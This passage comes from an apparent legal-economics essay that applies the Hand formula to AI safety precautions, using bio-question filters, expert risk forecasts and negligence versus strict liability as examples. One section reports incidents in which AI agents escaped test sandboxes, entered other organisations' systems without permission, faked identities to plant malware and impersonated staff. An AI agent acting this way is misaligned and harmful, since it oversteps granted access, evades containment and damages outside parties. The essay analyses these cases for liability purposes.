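One reason is that attackers try again. If a filter stops 90 percent of attempts and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, somebody who makes 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can also split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, or spread the parts over several accounts. But a project that needs answers to dozens of different questions requires getting past the filter many times, and a company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests can stop most people before their twentieth attempt. The test result alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

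Attackers also have other sources, including textbooks, search engines and other companies' models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies of AI and biological attacks and criticized one for not comparing AI with the internet. The studies that did make this comparison either found no statistically significant benefit from AI or did not report whether the benefit was significant. The models they tested are now long out of date, but studies of newer models still need to make the same comparison.

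Peppin and colleagues also stress that information is only an early step. An attacker still needs equipment, materials, practical skill and a way to release what they make. These later steps lower the risk both with and without a filter, so on their own they would shrink ΔP but leave r unchanged. They change r when the people the filter stops are not the ones who would have completed the later steps.

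Suppose 100 people ask a model for help. Ninety are novices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack if the model answers, and ten are trained biologists, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The filter stops all the novices but none of the biologists, who know how to disguise their questions. Harmful answers fall by 90 percent, but the expected number of attacks falls by only about 8 percent. The filter would do much better in Righetti's model, where AI teaches novices enough that they account for most of the risk. Two experts who accept the same test result could therefore disagree about r by a factor of ten because they disagree about who can use the answers.

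An expert can combine these adjustments. Take an invented case in which the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 0.1 percent from all human causes, and 40 percent of this risk depends on answers from the defendant's model. The filter blocks 90 percent of harmful requests in tests, but only half of the serious attackers once they have adapted to it. Half of those it blocks find equally good help elsewhere. Then

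ΔP = 0.1% × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points.

The filter removes a tenth of the total risk rather than nine-tenths, but it would still prevent at least ten expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, that is worth at least $100 million a year, so a plaintiff wouldn't need the 90 percent figure to show that a developer failed the Hand formula by refusing to spend $50 million a year on the filter.

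### Records of escapes from test environments

For some precautions, an expert can count actual failures, and the best current example is isolating the environments in which companies test AI agents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and entered another organization's real systems without permission. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), so it found about one incident per 47,000 runs.

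The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a far higher rate. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 runs, or about 8 percent. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case in which an agent faked identities to plant malware.

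The British rate of 8 percent is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's rate of 1 in 47,000, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins to other organizations' systems across a very large collection of tests, while the institute counted any unauthorized action online in a small number of runs. A plaintiff will prefer the higher rate and a defendant the lower one, but neither is P0 unless the defendant's tests resembled the tests that produced it.

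The counts are also probably too low, because Anthropic found these incidents only by looking back and could find only what was in its records. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Incidents also continued after the summer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organization's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff, though they accessed no private data.

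Even a low failure rate per run can make a failure likely over a year. At Anthropic's rate, a company that conducts another 141,006 runs should expect about three incidents and has about a 95 percent chance of at least one. The expert must therefore say whether P0 is the chance per run or per year, and compare it with the precaution's cost over the same number of runs.

Estimating P1 is harder. Suppose a company improves its isolation and then has no incidents in 100,000 runs. At Anthropic's old rate, it would have expected only about two, so it would have a 12 percent chance of seeing none even if the improvement did nothing. A plaintiff also may not be able to use the improvement as evidence, because federal evidence rules generally bar using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence.

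A better method is to go through the known incidents and ask whether the precaution would have stopped each one. If an outside check of the network would have prevented two out of three, the best guess for r is 67 percent. But with only three cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 99 percent, so the expert should also explain how the check would have prevented the incidents.

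An expert can use these incidents to estimate how often isolation fails, but not how often a failure leads to disaster. Multiplying the rate of escapes by the loss from a catastrophe assumes that every escape is catastrophic. The expert needs either the average loss from an escape or an estimate of the share of escapes that would do catastrophic damage.

### What an expert's report should contain

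Federal procedure already requires most retained experts to disclose the reasons for their opinions and the data they considered. For an opinion about ΔP, the disclosure should include P0, P1, the baseline, a range, and the source of each number. The table shows how an expert might report on the hypothetical filter above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people |
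| Precaution | A filter on biological questions, running for the year after release |
| Baseline | The defendant trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and bans suspicious accounts; two rivals have filters and one does not |
| P0 | 0.10% for the year, from published forecasts made before the release |
| P1 | 0.09%, from P0, the filter's test results and the expert's judgment about adaptation and switching |
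| ΔP | 0.01 percentage points, with a range of 0.002 to 0.04 |

P0 and P1 must describe the same harm over the same period. Then risks that the filter can't affect appear in both numbers and cancel out when the expert subtracts. How broadly the expert defines the harm therefore has little effect on ΔP, but it has a large effect on r. The filter in the table removes 10 percent of the risk from all human causes and 25 percent of the risk that runs through the defendant's model. Multiplying the 25 percent by the 0.1 percent total would make ΔP two and a half times too large, so an expert who reports r should state which risk it is a share of.

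To find the range for ΔP, the expert should calculate P0 and P1 from one set of assumptions, take the difference, and repeat this with many other sets. Each pair has to share assumptions because much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both scenarios, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic. Subtracting the top of Righetti's range for the lower-risk scenario (1.4 percent) from the bottom of the range with AI help (0.15 percent) would wrongly suggest that the AI might lower the risk by more than a percentage point. The expert should also say whether the central figure is a median or a mean. The Hand formula uses expected losses and so needs the mean, which can be much higher than the median when the range is as lopsided as Righetti's.

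The expert should mark each source as a measurement, a published forecast or a personal judgment. The test results in the table are measurements. The table also includes the assumptions that half of the serious attackers would get past the filter and that half of those it blocked would find help elsewhere. These are judgments, and they reduce the filter's estimated effect far more than any measured number does. Each source should also carry a date, so the judge can tell what the developer could have known when it decided not to use the filter.

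## When experts disagree about the total, the change or both

An expert who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.10 percent without a filter and 0.09 percent with it will usually face an expert for the other side whose P0 is very different. A judge might conclude that the two can't agree about ΔP either. That doesn't follow, because ΔP also depends on the relative reduction, the share of the risk that the precaution removes:

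ΔP = P0 × r.

### Five experts and one precaution

Suppose five experts assess the same precaution, against the same harm and over the same year.

| Expert | P0 | r | ΔP (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 50% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Baker | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Chen | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Diaz | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Evans | 10% | −5% | −0.5 |

Abbott puts the chance of a disaster at 50% and thinks the precaution would lower it to 49.5%. Baker puts the chance at 1% and thinks the precaution would lower it to 0.5%. Their totals differ by a factor of fifty, but both expect the precaution to remove half a percentage point of risk. If they also agree about the burden and the loss, they must agree about whether the defendant failed the Hand formula.

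Chen and Diaz estimate the same total risk, but Diaz expects the precaution to reduce it by twenty times as much. If the precaution cost $100 million and the loss from a catastrophe was $10 billion, Diaz would value the precaution at $400 million and call the defendant negligent for not taking it. Chen would value it at $20 million and disagree that the defendant was negligent.

Evans thinks the precaution would raise the risk. Experts can disagree about whether a precaution raises or lowers risk even when they agree about how it works. They might all accept, for example, that the filter on malicious code obstructs both criminals and security researchers. Evans thinks that obstructing criminals lowers the risk by 0.3 points and that obstructing researchers raises it by 0.8. On that view, the developer was right to leave the filter out even if it was free, and raising the total while r stays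 at −5 percent strengthens the case against the filter.

### Precautions that shift the odds

An expert who changes P0 has to decide whether to change r too. If every route to the harm passes through the safeguard, like a lock on the only door, keeping r fixed is reasonable. Doubling P0 then doubles ΔP.

Many precautions close only one of several routes. Suppose the route that a precaution closes has a 10 percent chance of leading to a disaster, and the other routes together have an independent chance b. Then

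ΔP = 10% × (1 − b).

If a precaution blocks a route that has a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster, and there are no other routes, it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If other routes have a 90 percent chance of causing the disaster, the total risk without the precaution is 91 percent, but the precaution lowers it by only one point, because nine times out of ten the disaster would have happened by another route.

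A common way to model this kind of diminishing effect uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the log-odds model, a precaution lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, d, whatever the starting probability:

ln(P1 / (1 − P1)) = ln(P0 / (1 − P0)) − d.

If d is 0.1, the precaution cuts the odds by about 9.5 percent. The table shows what this does to three different totals.

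| P0 | P1 | ΔP (percentage points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 | 9.4% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

When d is small, ΔP is roughly d × P0 × (1 − P0), which is largest when P0 is 50 percent. With the same d, an optimist who puts P0 at 1 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 99 percent nearly agree about ΔP, while someone who puts it at 50 percent expects the precaution to reduce the risk by about 25 times as much.

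The choice of model matters less for the smaller risks that most lawsuits would involve. When P0 is below about 10 percent, 1 − P0 is close to one, so a fixed d gives a nearly fixed r. If two experts agree about d but one puts the total at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent, the second expert's ΔP will be about nine times the first's. For larger totals, an expert should explain which model fits how the harm comes about.

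It is hard to tell from survey answers which model people have in mind. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about a scenario in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce AI risks. The experts' probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and their probability of one from competition between developers fell from 16.6 to 7 percent. The largest reductions were mostly for risks that started high, perhaps because these risks are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or just because they had further to fall. The study could not separate these explanations. The experts also received only a brief description of the scenario, so they may have imagined different policies.

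### Where forecasters disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most detailed study of disagreement about AI risk. Its participants, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics (nine of them superforecasters), spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics.

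The participants also forecast the risk assuming that various things happened by 2030. Four of these were measures that might reduce the risk. The table gives each group's median risk without and with each measure, and the values of r that those medians imply.

| Measure | Worried group | r | Skeptics | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 27.77% → 18% | 35% | 0.14% → 0.10% | 29% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body that includes the US and China | 22.22% → 17% | 23% | 0.12% → 0.10% | 17% |
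| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 21.75% → 9% | 59% | 0.10% → 0.09% | 10% |
| US law requiring tests before deployment | 21% → 21% | 0% | 0.10% → 0.10% | 0% |

The groups expect similar relative reductions (r) from regulation, but ΔP is 9.77 points for the worried group and 0.04 for the skeptics. The worried group's ΔP is more than 200 times as large, almost entirely because its total is higher. For the pause, the groups disagree about both the total and r. They agree that ΔP is about zero for required testing, although the worried group's total is about 200 times the skeptics'.

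The last row is weak evidence in defense of a developer accused of skipping a test. The forecasts concern a legal requirement for everyone and an existential catastrophe, and participants spent at most ten minutes on each. Rosenberg and colleagues also believe that most participants took into account what each event would reveal about the world. If the US passes a testing law because AI has become frightening, the bad news could cancel out the benefit of the tests and leave the forecast unchanged.

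The figures for risk without a measure are less direct still. Participants gave their total (T), the chance that the measure would happen (q) and the risk if it did (P1). Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the rest from those answers. This is the formula for forecasts that already assume some precautions, rearranged:

P0 = (T − q × P1) / (1 − q).

In one of their illustrations, a participant puts the total risk at 25 percent, gives an event a 20 percent chance, and would lower the risk estimate to 6.2 percent if the event happened. P0, the risk if the event does not happen, is then about 29.7 percent. Small errors in the answers can greatly change the skeptics' results, because a change from 0.10 to 0.09 percent is about as small as a rounded forecast can show.

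Even the direction of the change in these forecasts differed between a short and a long version of the question. Participants considered a series of accidents in which AI kills increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, assuming that such accidents happened raised the worried group's median estimate of the risk from about 23 to 37 percent. In the version that took about an hour, the same assumption lowered it from about 23 to 17 percent. One plausible reason is that people first thought about how dangerous the AI must be, and later about how governments would react. A court should give little weight to an expert's quick answer about whether a precaution helps.

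### Whether these disagreements affect r

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap between the groups to four main questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. The first three are mostly about P0. Timing is a large part of the dispute, since the groups gave similar estimates for the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40 percent, on a definition that included a large fall in population or well-being. Much of this disagreement is irrelevant to a filter that would have run for one year.

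The answer to the fourth question affects the baseline, so it can change both P0 and r. Someone who expects governments and other companies to catch most problems will have a lower total, and may also think that one more safeguard at one company adds little. But some people have low totals because they think safeguards work. One skeptic complained that AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". Like Baker, this skeptic has a low total and a high r.

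Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern. He surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent that may escape control. Thirty-five percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who believe this think one precaution, an off switch, would remove nearly all the risk from a misbehaving system, and they also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the statement was 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers. However, only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship program.

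Public arguments between AI experts are often about the same issue. *Why They Disagree* (2025) identifies the premises on which speakers in AI debates disagree, and finds that disputes about existential risk are mostly about what will happen and what causes it, rather than which outcomes are desirable. In its account, Yann LeCun thinks developers can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent safety from a superintelligence. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is a question about r.

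The disagreement may still not matter for the system in a particular lawsuit. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two groups with opposed forecasts looked for points of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect its effects to be gradual, like those of electricity. All five think that developers should not rely on alignment, meaning training an AI to behave as people intend, as their only defense, and that other ways of controlling AI help with weaker systems. They disagree about AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at almost everything, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the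 claim that control without alignment is enough.

In a suit over the failure to isolate an AI agent, experts from both groups might give similar values of r if the agent were far less capable than a superhuman one, but probably not if it were superhuman. A lawyer should therefore ask an expert about the defendant's system before asking about AI in general.

More discussion is unlikely to settle the total risk in time for a trial. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could summarize each other's arguments well but barely changed their estimates. Learning the answer to the best question they found about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the skeptics and the worried group. Each group also said it would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds (superforecasters for the skeptics, alignment researchers for the worried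 group). An expert's agreement with colleagues in the same camp therefore adds little independent support.

### Support for the same safety measures

People who disagree about the total risk often support the same measures. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen all support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that developers disclose their safety measures.

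The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* quotes a skeptic who thought that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, since both "easily cross the threshold". This makes sense for a cheap safeguard. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth 25 times as much to someone who puts the total at 25 percent, but it may be well worth its cost on either estimate.

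Experts also agree on some research priorities and methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement among its contributors, although they set out to record points of agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report's finding that experts broadly agree on judging open models by their "marginal" risk but disagree about its size. Marginal risk here means the risk that a model adds, so this agreement doesn't supply a ΔP for any safeguard.

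Experts who support a safeguard are saying, at most, that they think its benefits exceed its costs. This limits how much a plaintiff can use their support as evidence that an omitted safeguard would have worked. Three experts could support the same pre-release test while believing that it would reduce the risk by 0.001, 0.1 and 5 percentage points, respectively. The first may think the test costs almost nothing, or that the loss would be enormous. A survey that records only whether they support the test would miss these differences. Another expert might oppose a test with a large ΔP because it would delay a useful product.

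People also support measures for reasons unrelated to the harm in a lawsuit. They may like audits because they distrust large companies or want the public to be informed. Many polls also ask about goals too vague to have a ΔP, because the goals don't specify a precaution that a company could have taken on a given date. In 2023, for example, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

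Ratings of responsibility have the same problem. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study generally rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing the risks. The rating combined a developer's obligation to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm, so even a perfect score would not show what harm one more test would have prevented.

Broad support for a precaution helps a plaintiff show that the developer should have considered it. If people who reject alarming forecasts still recommend independent audits, the developer can't easily argue that only alarmists thought audits were worthwhile. The plaintiff must still estimate how much an audit would have reduced the risk.

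### Averages that nobody believes

A court or regulator may want to combine the views of several experts. If it averages their totals, averages their relative reductions and multiplies the results, it can get a ΔP far from what any of them believes. Abbott and Baker both believe that ΔP is 0.5 percentage points. Their average total is (50% + 1%) / 2, or 25.5 percent, and their average relative reduction is also 25.5 percent. The product is about 6.5 percentage points, or thirteen times the figure either expert gives.

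The error arises because the expert with the high total has the low r. Averaging P0 and r separately discards that connection and in effect applies some of Baker's optimism about the precaution to Abbott's high estimate of the total. If experts with high totals also have high values of r, multiplying the averages gives too low a figure instead. Suppose one expert has a P0 of 50 percent and an r of 50 percent, for a ΔP of 25 percentage points, and another has 1 percent for both, for a ΔP of 0.01 points. Their average ΔP is about 12.5 points, but multiplying the averages gives 6.5, about half as much.

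The right method is to calculate each expert's ΔP and then average the results, which gives 0.5 points for Abbott and Baker. Averaging P0 and P1 separately is also safe, because ΔP is the difference between them. Abbott's figures are 50 and 49.5 percent and Baker's are 1 and 0.5 percent, so the averages are 25.5 and 25 percent, and the difference is still 0.5 points. Averaging separately works only if both averages include the same experts with the same weights, and it doesn't work with medians.

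Lawyers can make a worse version of the mistake by choosing the most helpful number from each witness. A plaintiff who multiplied Abbott's total by Baker's r would claim a reduction of 25 points, fifty times what either expert believes, while a defendant who multiplied Baker's total by Abbott's r would claim 0.01 points, one-fiftieth of what either believes. An expert makes the same mistake by taking the total from a survey and r from a company's test of its filter. Perhaps nobody who answered the survey believes the filter would have that effect on the risk they had in mind.

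An average can also depend too much on one expert. If nine experts put ΔP at 0.01 points and a tenth puts it at 10, the average is about 1 point. The tenth expert might be right, and the Hand formula calls for an average rather than a median. But because that average comes almost entirely from one expert's estimate, a judge should look closely at that expert's reasons.

### The break-even question

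Often no one needs to combine the estimates at all. The Hand formula asks whether B is less than ΔP × L, which is the same as asking whether ΔP is greater than B / L. That ratio is the break-even reduction, the smallest ΔP that justifies the precaution. A court can use it in four steps:

1. Fix the precaution, the baseline, the harm and the period.
2. Divide the burden by the loss to get the break-even reduction.
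3. Get P0 and P1 from each expert, and subtract one from the other without mixing in anybody else's figures.
4. See which side of the break-even reduction each expert's ΔP falls on.

If every ΔP falls on the same side, the experts' disagreement about the total does not affect the result.

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and would guard against a disaster that causes $20 billion of damage. The precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the annual probability of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points ($20 million divided by $20 billion). Chen thinks it would lower the probability by 0.2 points, which makes it worth $40 million a year. Baker thinks it would lower the probability by 0.5 points, which makes it worth $100 million a year. Under the Hand formula, both conclude that a developer was negligent if it refused to spend the $20 million, even though Chen's estimate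 of the total risk is ten times Baker's.

| Burden per year | Break-even reduction | Chen (0.2 points) | Baker (0.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.1 points | Negligent | Negligent |
| $60 million | 0.3 points | Not negligent | Negligent |
| $120 million | 0.6 points | Not negligent | Not negligent |

Chen and Baker disagree about breach only if the precaution costs between $40 million and $100 million. If it costs $60 million, the lawyers can work out how far off each expert's figures would have to be to change that expert's answer. Chen would change sides if r were more than 3 percent rather than 2, or if the total were more than 15 percent rather than 10. Baker would change sides if r were less than 30 percent rather than 50, or if the total were less than 0.6 percent rather than 1. Cross-examination should concentrate on whichever of these figures has the weakest support.

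A jury that can't reconcile the two might decide whom to believe, which can give a different result from weighing both opinions. If jurors think there is a 60 percent chance that Chen is right and a 40 percent chance that Baker is, believing Chen leads to a finding of no negligence. But the weighted average of ΔP is 0.32 points, which is worth $64 million, more than the $60 million burden. The average fits the formula better, because a careful developer who had both reports before the release and couldn't tell which was right would have had to allow for both. But the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and jurors may well prefer to pick a witness.

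The experts may also disagree about the loss. If Chen thought the disaster would cause only $10 billion of damage, Chen's break-even reduction for the $20 million precaution would be 0.2 points, equal to Chen's ΔP. When experts disagree about L, each should multiply their own ΔP by their own L, and the court should compare the results with B. If possible, experts should also give P0 and P1 before they see the break-even figure, since an expert who knows it may choose estimates that fall on one side of it.

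For losses on the scale of extinction, the break-even reduction is so small that large disagreements about ΔP hardly matter. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. The skeptics' reduction of 0.04 points from AI regulation would then be worth $32 trillion, and the worried group's would be worth over 200 times more. Either would justify nearly any safeguard. Even a forecast of no change is little help to a court, because a reduction of 0.005 points could have been rounded to zero and would still be worth $4 trillion. But plaintiffs can sue only over smaller disasters, where the break-even reduction can easily fall between two experts' estimates.

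### Disagreement as a defense

Experts can disagree about the total risk of catastrophe and still agree about how much a precaution would have changed it. Abbott and Baker disagree about the total as much as many real experts do, but they agree exactly about ΔP. If a developer argues that nobody can know the change because experts can't agree whether the total is 0.12 percent or 20 percent, the developer is confusing the two.

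The argument is weakest when the experts disagree about risks that the precaution would not have affected. One expert might expect a superintelligence to kill everyone in 2060, and another might think the idea absurd. If both think a model has a 2 percent chance of escaping its test environment this year, and that closing its network connections would halve that chance, they agree that ΔP for an escape is one percentage point. Their views about 2060 are irrelevant to a claim by someone whose computers the model damaged.

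The argument is stronger when the experts disagree about the risk that the precaution addresses, as the two groups did about AI regulation. They roughly agreed about r, so their disagreement about the total carried over to ΔP. But a court doesn't need to know ΔP exactly. The defendant should have taken the precaution if even the lowest credible estimate is above the break-even reduction, and the claim fails if even the highest is below it. The disagreement leaves the question of breach open only when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even reduction. A plaintiff who can't persuade the jury that the higher estimate is better may then lose.

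A developer who makes this argument should also expect questions about its other safeguards. If it paid for two filters based on uncertain estimates, it evidently thought it could decide sensibly about filters without knowing the total risk from AI. And if the omitted precaution was a test, the developer may be uncertain partly because it didn't run the test.

### If disaster is nearly certain

The opposite argument is that catastrophe is so likely that no precaution could have made a difference. The log-odds model gives this some support, since a shift of 0.1 lowers a 99 percent risk by only about 0.10 percentage points. But the same shift lowers a 1 percent risk by slightly less, and nobody would say that a 1 percent risk makes precautions futile. In the case with a $20 billion loss, the precaution is worth about $20.8 million to someone who starts at 99 percent and $18.9 million to someone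 who starts at 1 percent. If it costs $20 million, only the person who starts at 99 percent should take it.

At 99.9 percent, the figure Yampolskiy has given for doom, the same shift would remove only about 0.01 percentage points of risk and be worth about $2.1 million. So the argument can succeed if the defendant is certain enough and the log-odds model is right. If r is fixed instead, a higher total makes the precaution more valuable. A defendant therefore can't rely on the total alone and has to show that this precaution would have left nearly all of the risk in place, for example because the plaintiff would have suffered the same harm another way. That evidence might also defeat causation.

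People who estimate a high total risk do not generally think precautions are futile. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the worried group associated an international pause with a fall in the risk from 21.75 to 9 percent. Their forecasts were about existential catastrophe, not whether a particular company's model would injure a particular person.

The period over which experts measure the risk also matters. Someone can be sure that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and still think a filter would have prevented one this year. *Why They Disagree* reports Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee *permanent* safety. A precaution that delays a disaster by five years has a ΔP of zero if the expert considers only whether the disaster ever happens, but it gives everyone another five years of life. Measuring the risk over the period in which the precaution would have worked captures at least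 part of that benefit.

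## Legal questions that turn on total or remaining risk

A developer can take every precaution that passes the Hand test and still expose other people to a great deal of danger. The amount of danger that remains can determine whether the developer should have released its model at all, and whether it must pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. To prove causation, a plaintiff needs the relative reduction, r, because ΔP alone does not show whether the precaution would probably have prevented the injury.

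### When the precaution is not releasing the model

A plaintiff can argue that the developer should not have trained the model, or should not have released it. Abstaining is then the untaken precaution, so ΔP is all the risk that the release added, minus any risk that rival models would have posed instead. B includes everything the developer and its users would have gained from the model.

Suppose a release adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $100 million. The developer expects a profit of $60 million, and its users would gain another $90 million beyond what they pay. Abstaining would cost $150 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm, so the release was not negligent. A court that counted only the developer's profit would find it negligent.

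The plaintiff might do better by arguing for a delay. If six months of further testing would have cost $30 million and halved the added risk, the delay would have been worth $50 million. The developer should then have waited, even though it was right not to abandon the model.

### Activity levels

Economists distinguish a defendant's care from its activity level, meaning whether and how much it engages in the activity. Steven Shavell is the best-known source of the argument that negligence law controls care much better than activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, and that danger may outweigh the value of the view, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route if he drove carefully. Under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes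 even if it was careful, he would take the long route only if the view was worth the added danger.

An AI company's testing can raise the same problem. Suppose each test of an agent causes $300 of expected harm to outsiders even after the company has taken every worthwhile precaution. The first 1,000 tests each year are worth $500 apiece to the company, and the next 1,000 are worth $200 apiece. The next 1,000 therefore do $100,000 more harm than good. The company will still run them under a negligence rule, because it pays nothing for the harm that remains after reasonable care. Under strict liability it would pay for that harm, so it would stop at 1,000 tests.

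A negligence rule can also lead people to do too little of an activity. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* borrows an example from Gilo and Guttel. A factory can earn $1,000 while doing $110 of harm to its neighbors, or produce more and earn $1,100 while doing $130 of harm. A taller smokestack would prevent all the harm for $120. At the lower output, the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the factory owes nothing and keeps $1,000. At the higher output, the smokestack costs less than the harm, so the factory must build it and keeps $980. The factory therefore chooses the lower output, which is worth only $890 after subtracting the neighbors' losses, compared with $980 for the higher output with the smokestack. If the factory had to pay for all its harm, it would choose the higher output.

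Weil adds a third choice, which he calls the "mode" of an activity. A careful driver in a heavy SUV is more dangerous to pedestrians than an equally careful driver in a small car, but courts rarely ask whether the driver needed the SUV. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers.

### Would a court call the release negligent?

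In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to leave the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood model outside the negligence inquiry. He writes that if he hit someone with his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court could in principle compare the value of the trip with its danger, but he argues that judges and juries have no good way to measure what a trip is worth to the driver.

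Ramakrishnan thinks this understates what negligence law can do. He cites Stephen Gilles, who pointed out that people can describe many risky decisions as either too much activity or too little care. Releasing an unpredictable model could fit either description. A comment in the second Restatement, like the 1934 version, allows a court to weigh the risk against the utility of the conduct itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

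In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball just outside her home, Lord Reid considered how likely such an injury was and how serious it might be, but not how hard it was to prevent. He wrote that if a club can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. His test leaves out B and depends on the total risk from playing cricket at that ground. He still found for the club because he thought the risk was extremely small.

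These authorities show that a court can find a defendant negligent for not abstaining. They are weaker evidence that courts will often do so in AI cases. The standard in *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, while a frontier model may be useful to nearly all its users and dangerous to a few other people. A comment in the third Restatement also allows judges to rule, on policy grounds, that a manufacturer has no duty to refrain from making a product.

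Ramakrishnan answers that judges defer to social norms about driving, and that no similar norm permits companies to release systems that might do serious harm in ways nobody can predict. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions, which suggests that they don't expect jurors to accept the other defense. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without separating care from activity. If a judge lets such a claim reach the jury, the total risk of the release may well decide it.

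### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts impose strict liability on a short list of activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The second Restatement lists six factors, including the size of the risk and whether reasonable care can eliminate it.

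The relevant quantity is residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. It can lead to the opposite conclusion from ΔP, as two invented cases show.

| Activity | Risk without precautions | Risk with reasonable care | ΔP from all the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an agent that a company can isolate | 10% | 0.01% | 9.99 points |
| Releasing a model that nobody can reliably control | 2% | 1.9% | 0.1 points |

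Negligence law can handle the agent, because precautions remove nearly all of its danger. They remove little of the model's danger, so the model is the better candidate for strict liability. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady 2013) finds that courts impose strict liability when the risk is large and reasonable precautions are ineffective against it. The defendant then pays for what courts call "unavoidable accidents", those that reasonable care would not have prevented.

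An expert can't simply use P1 from a negligence case as the residual risk. P1 is the risk after one named precaution, and it equals the residual risk only if the developer also took every other reasonable precaution.

Strict liability is also limited to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In Grady's example, a business uses a machine that is abnormally dangerous because it throws rocks. A neighbor who loses customers because of the machine's noise cannot recover under strict liability. Similarly, a developer that is strictly liable because its model might escape human control would not be strictly liable when the model gives a patient bad advice about her medicine.

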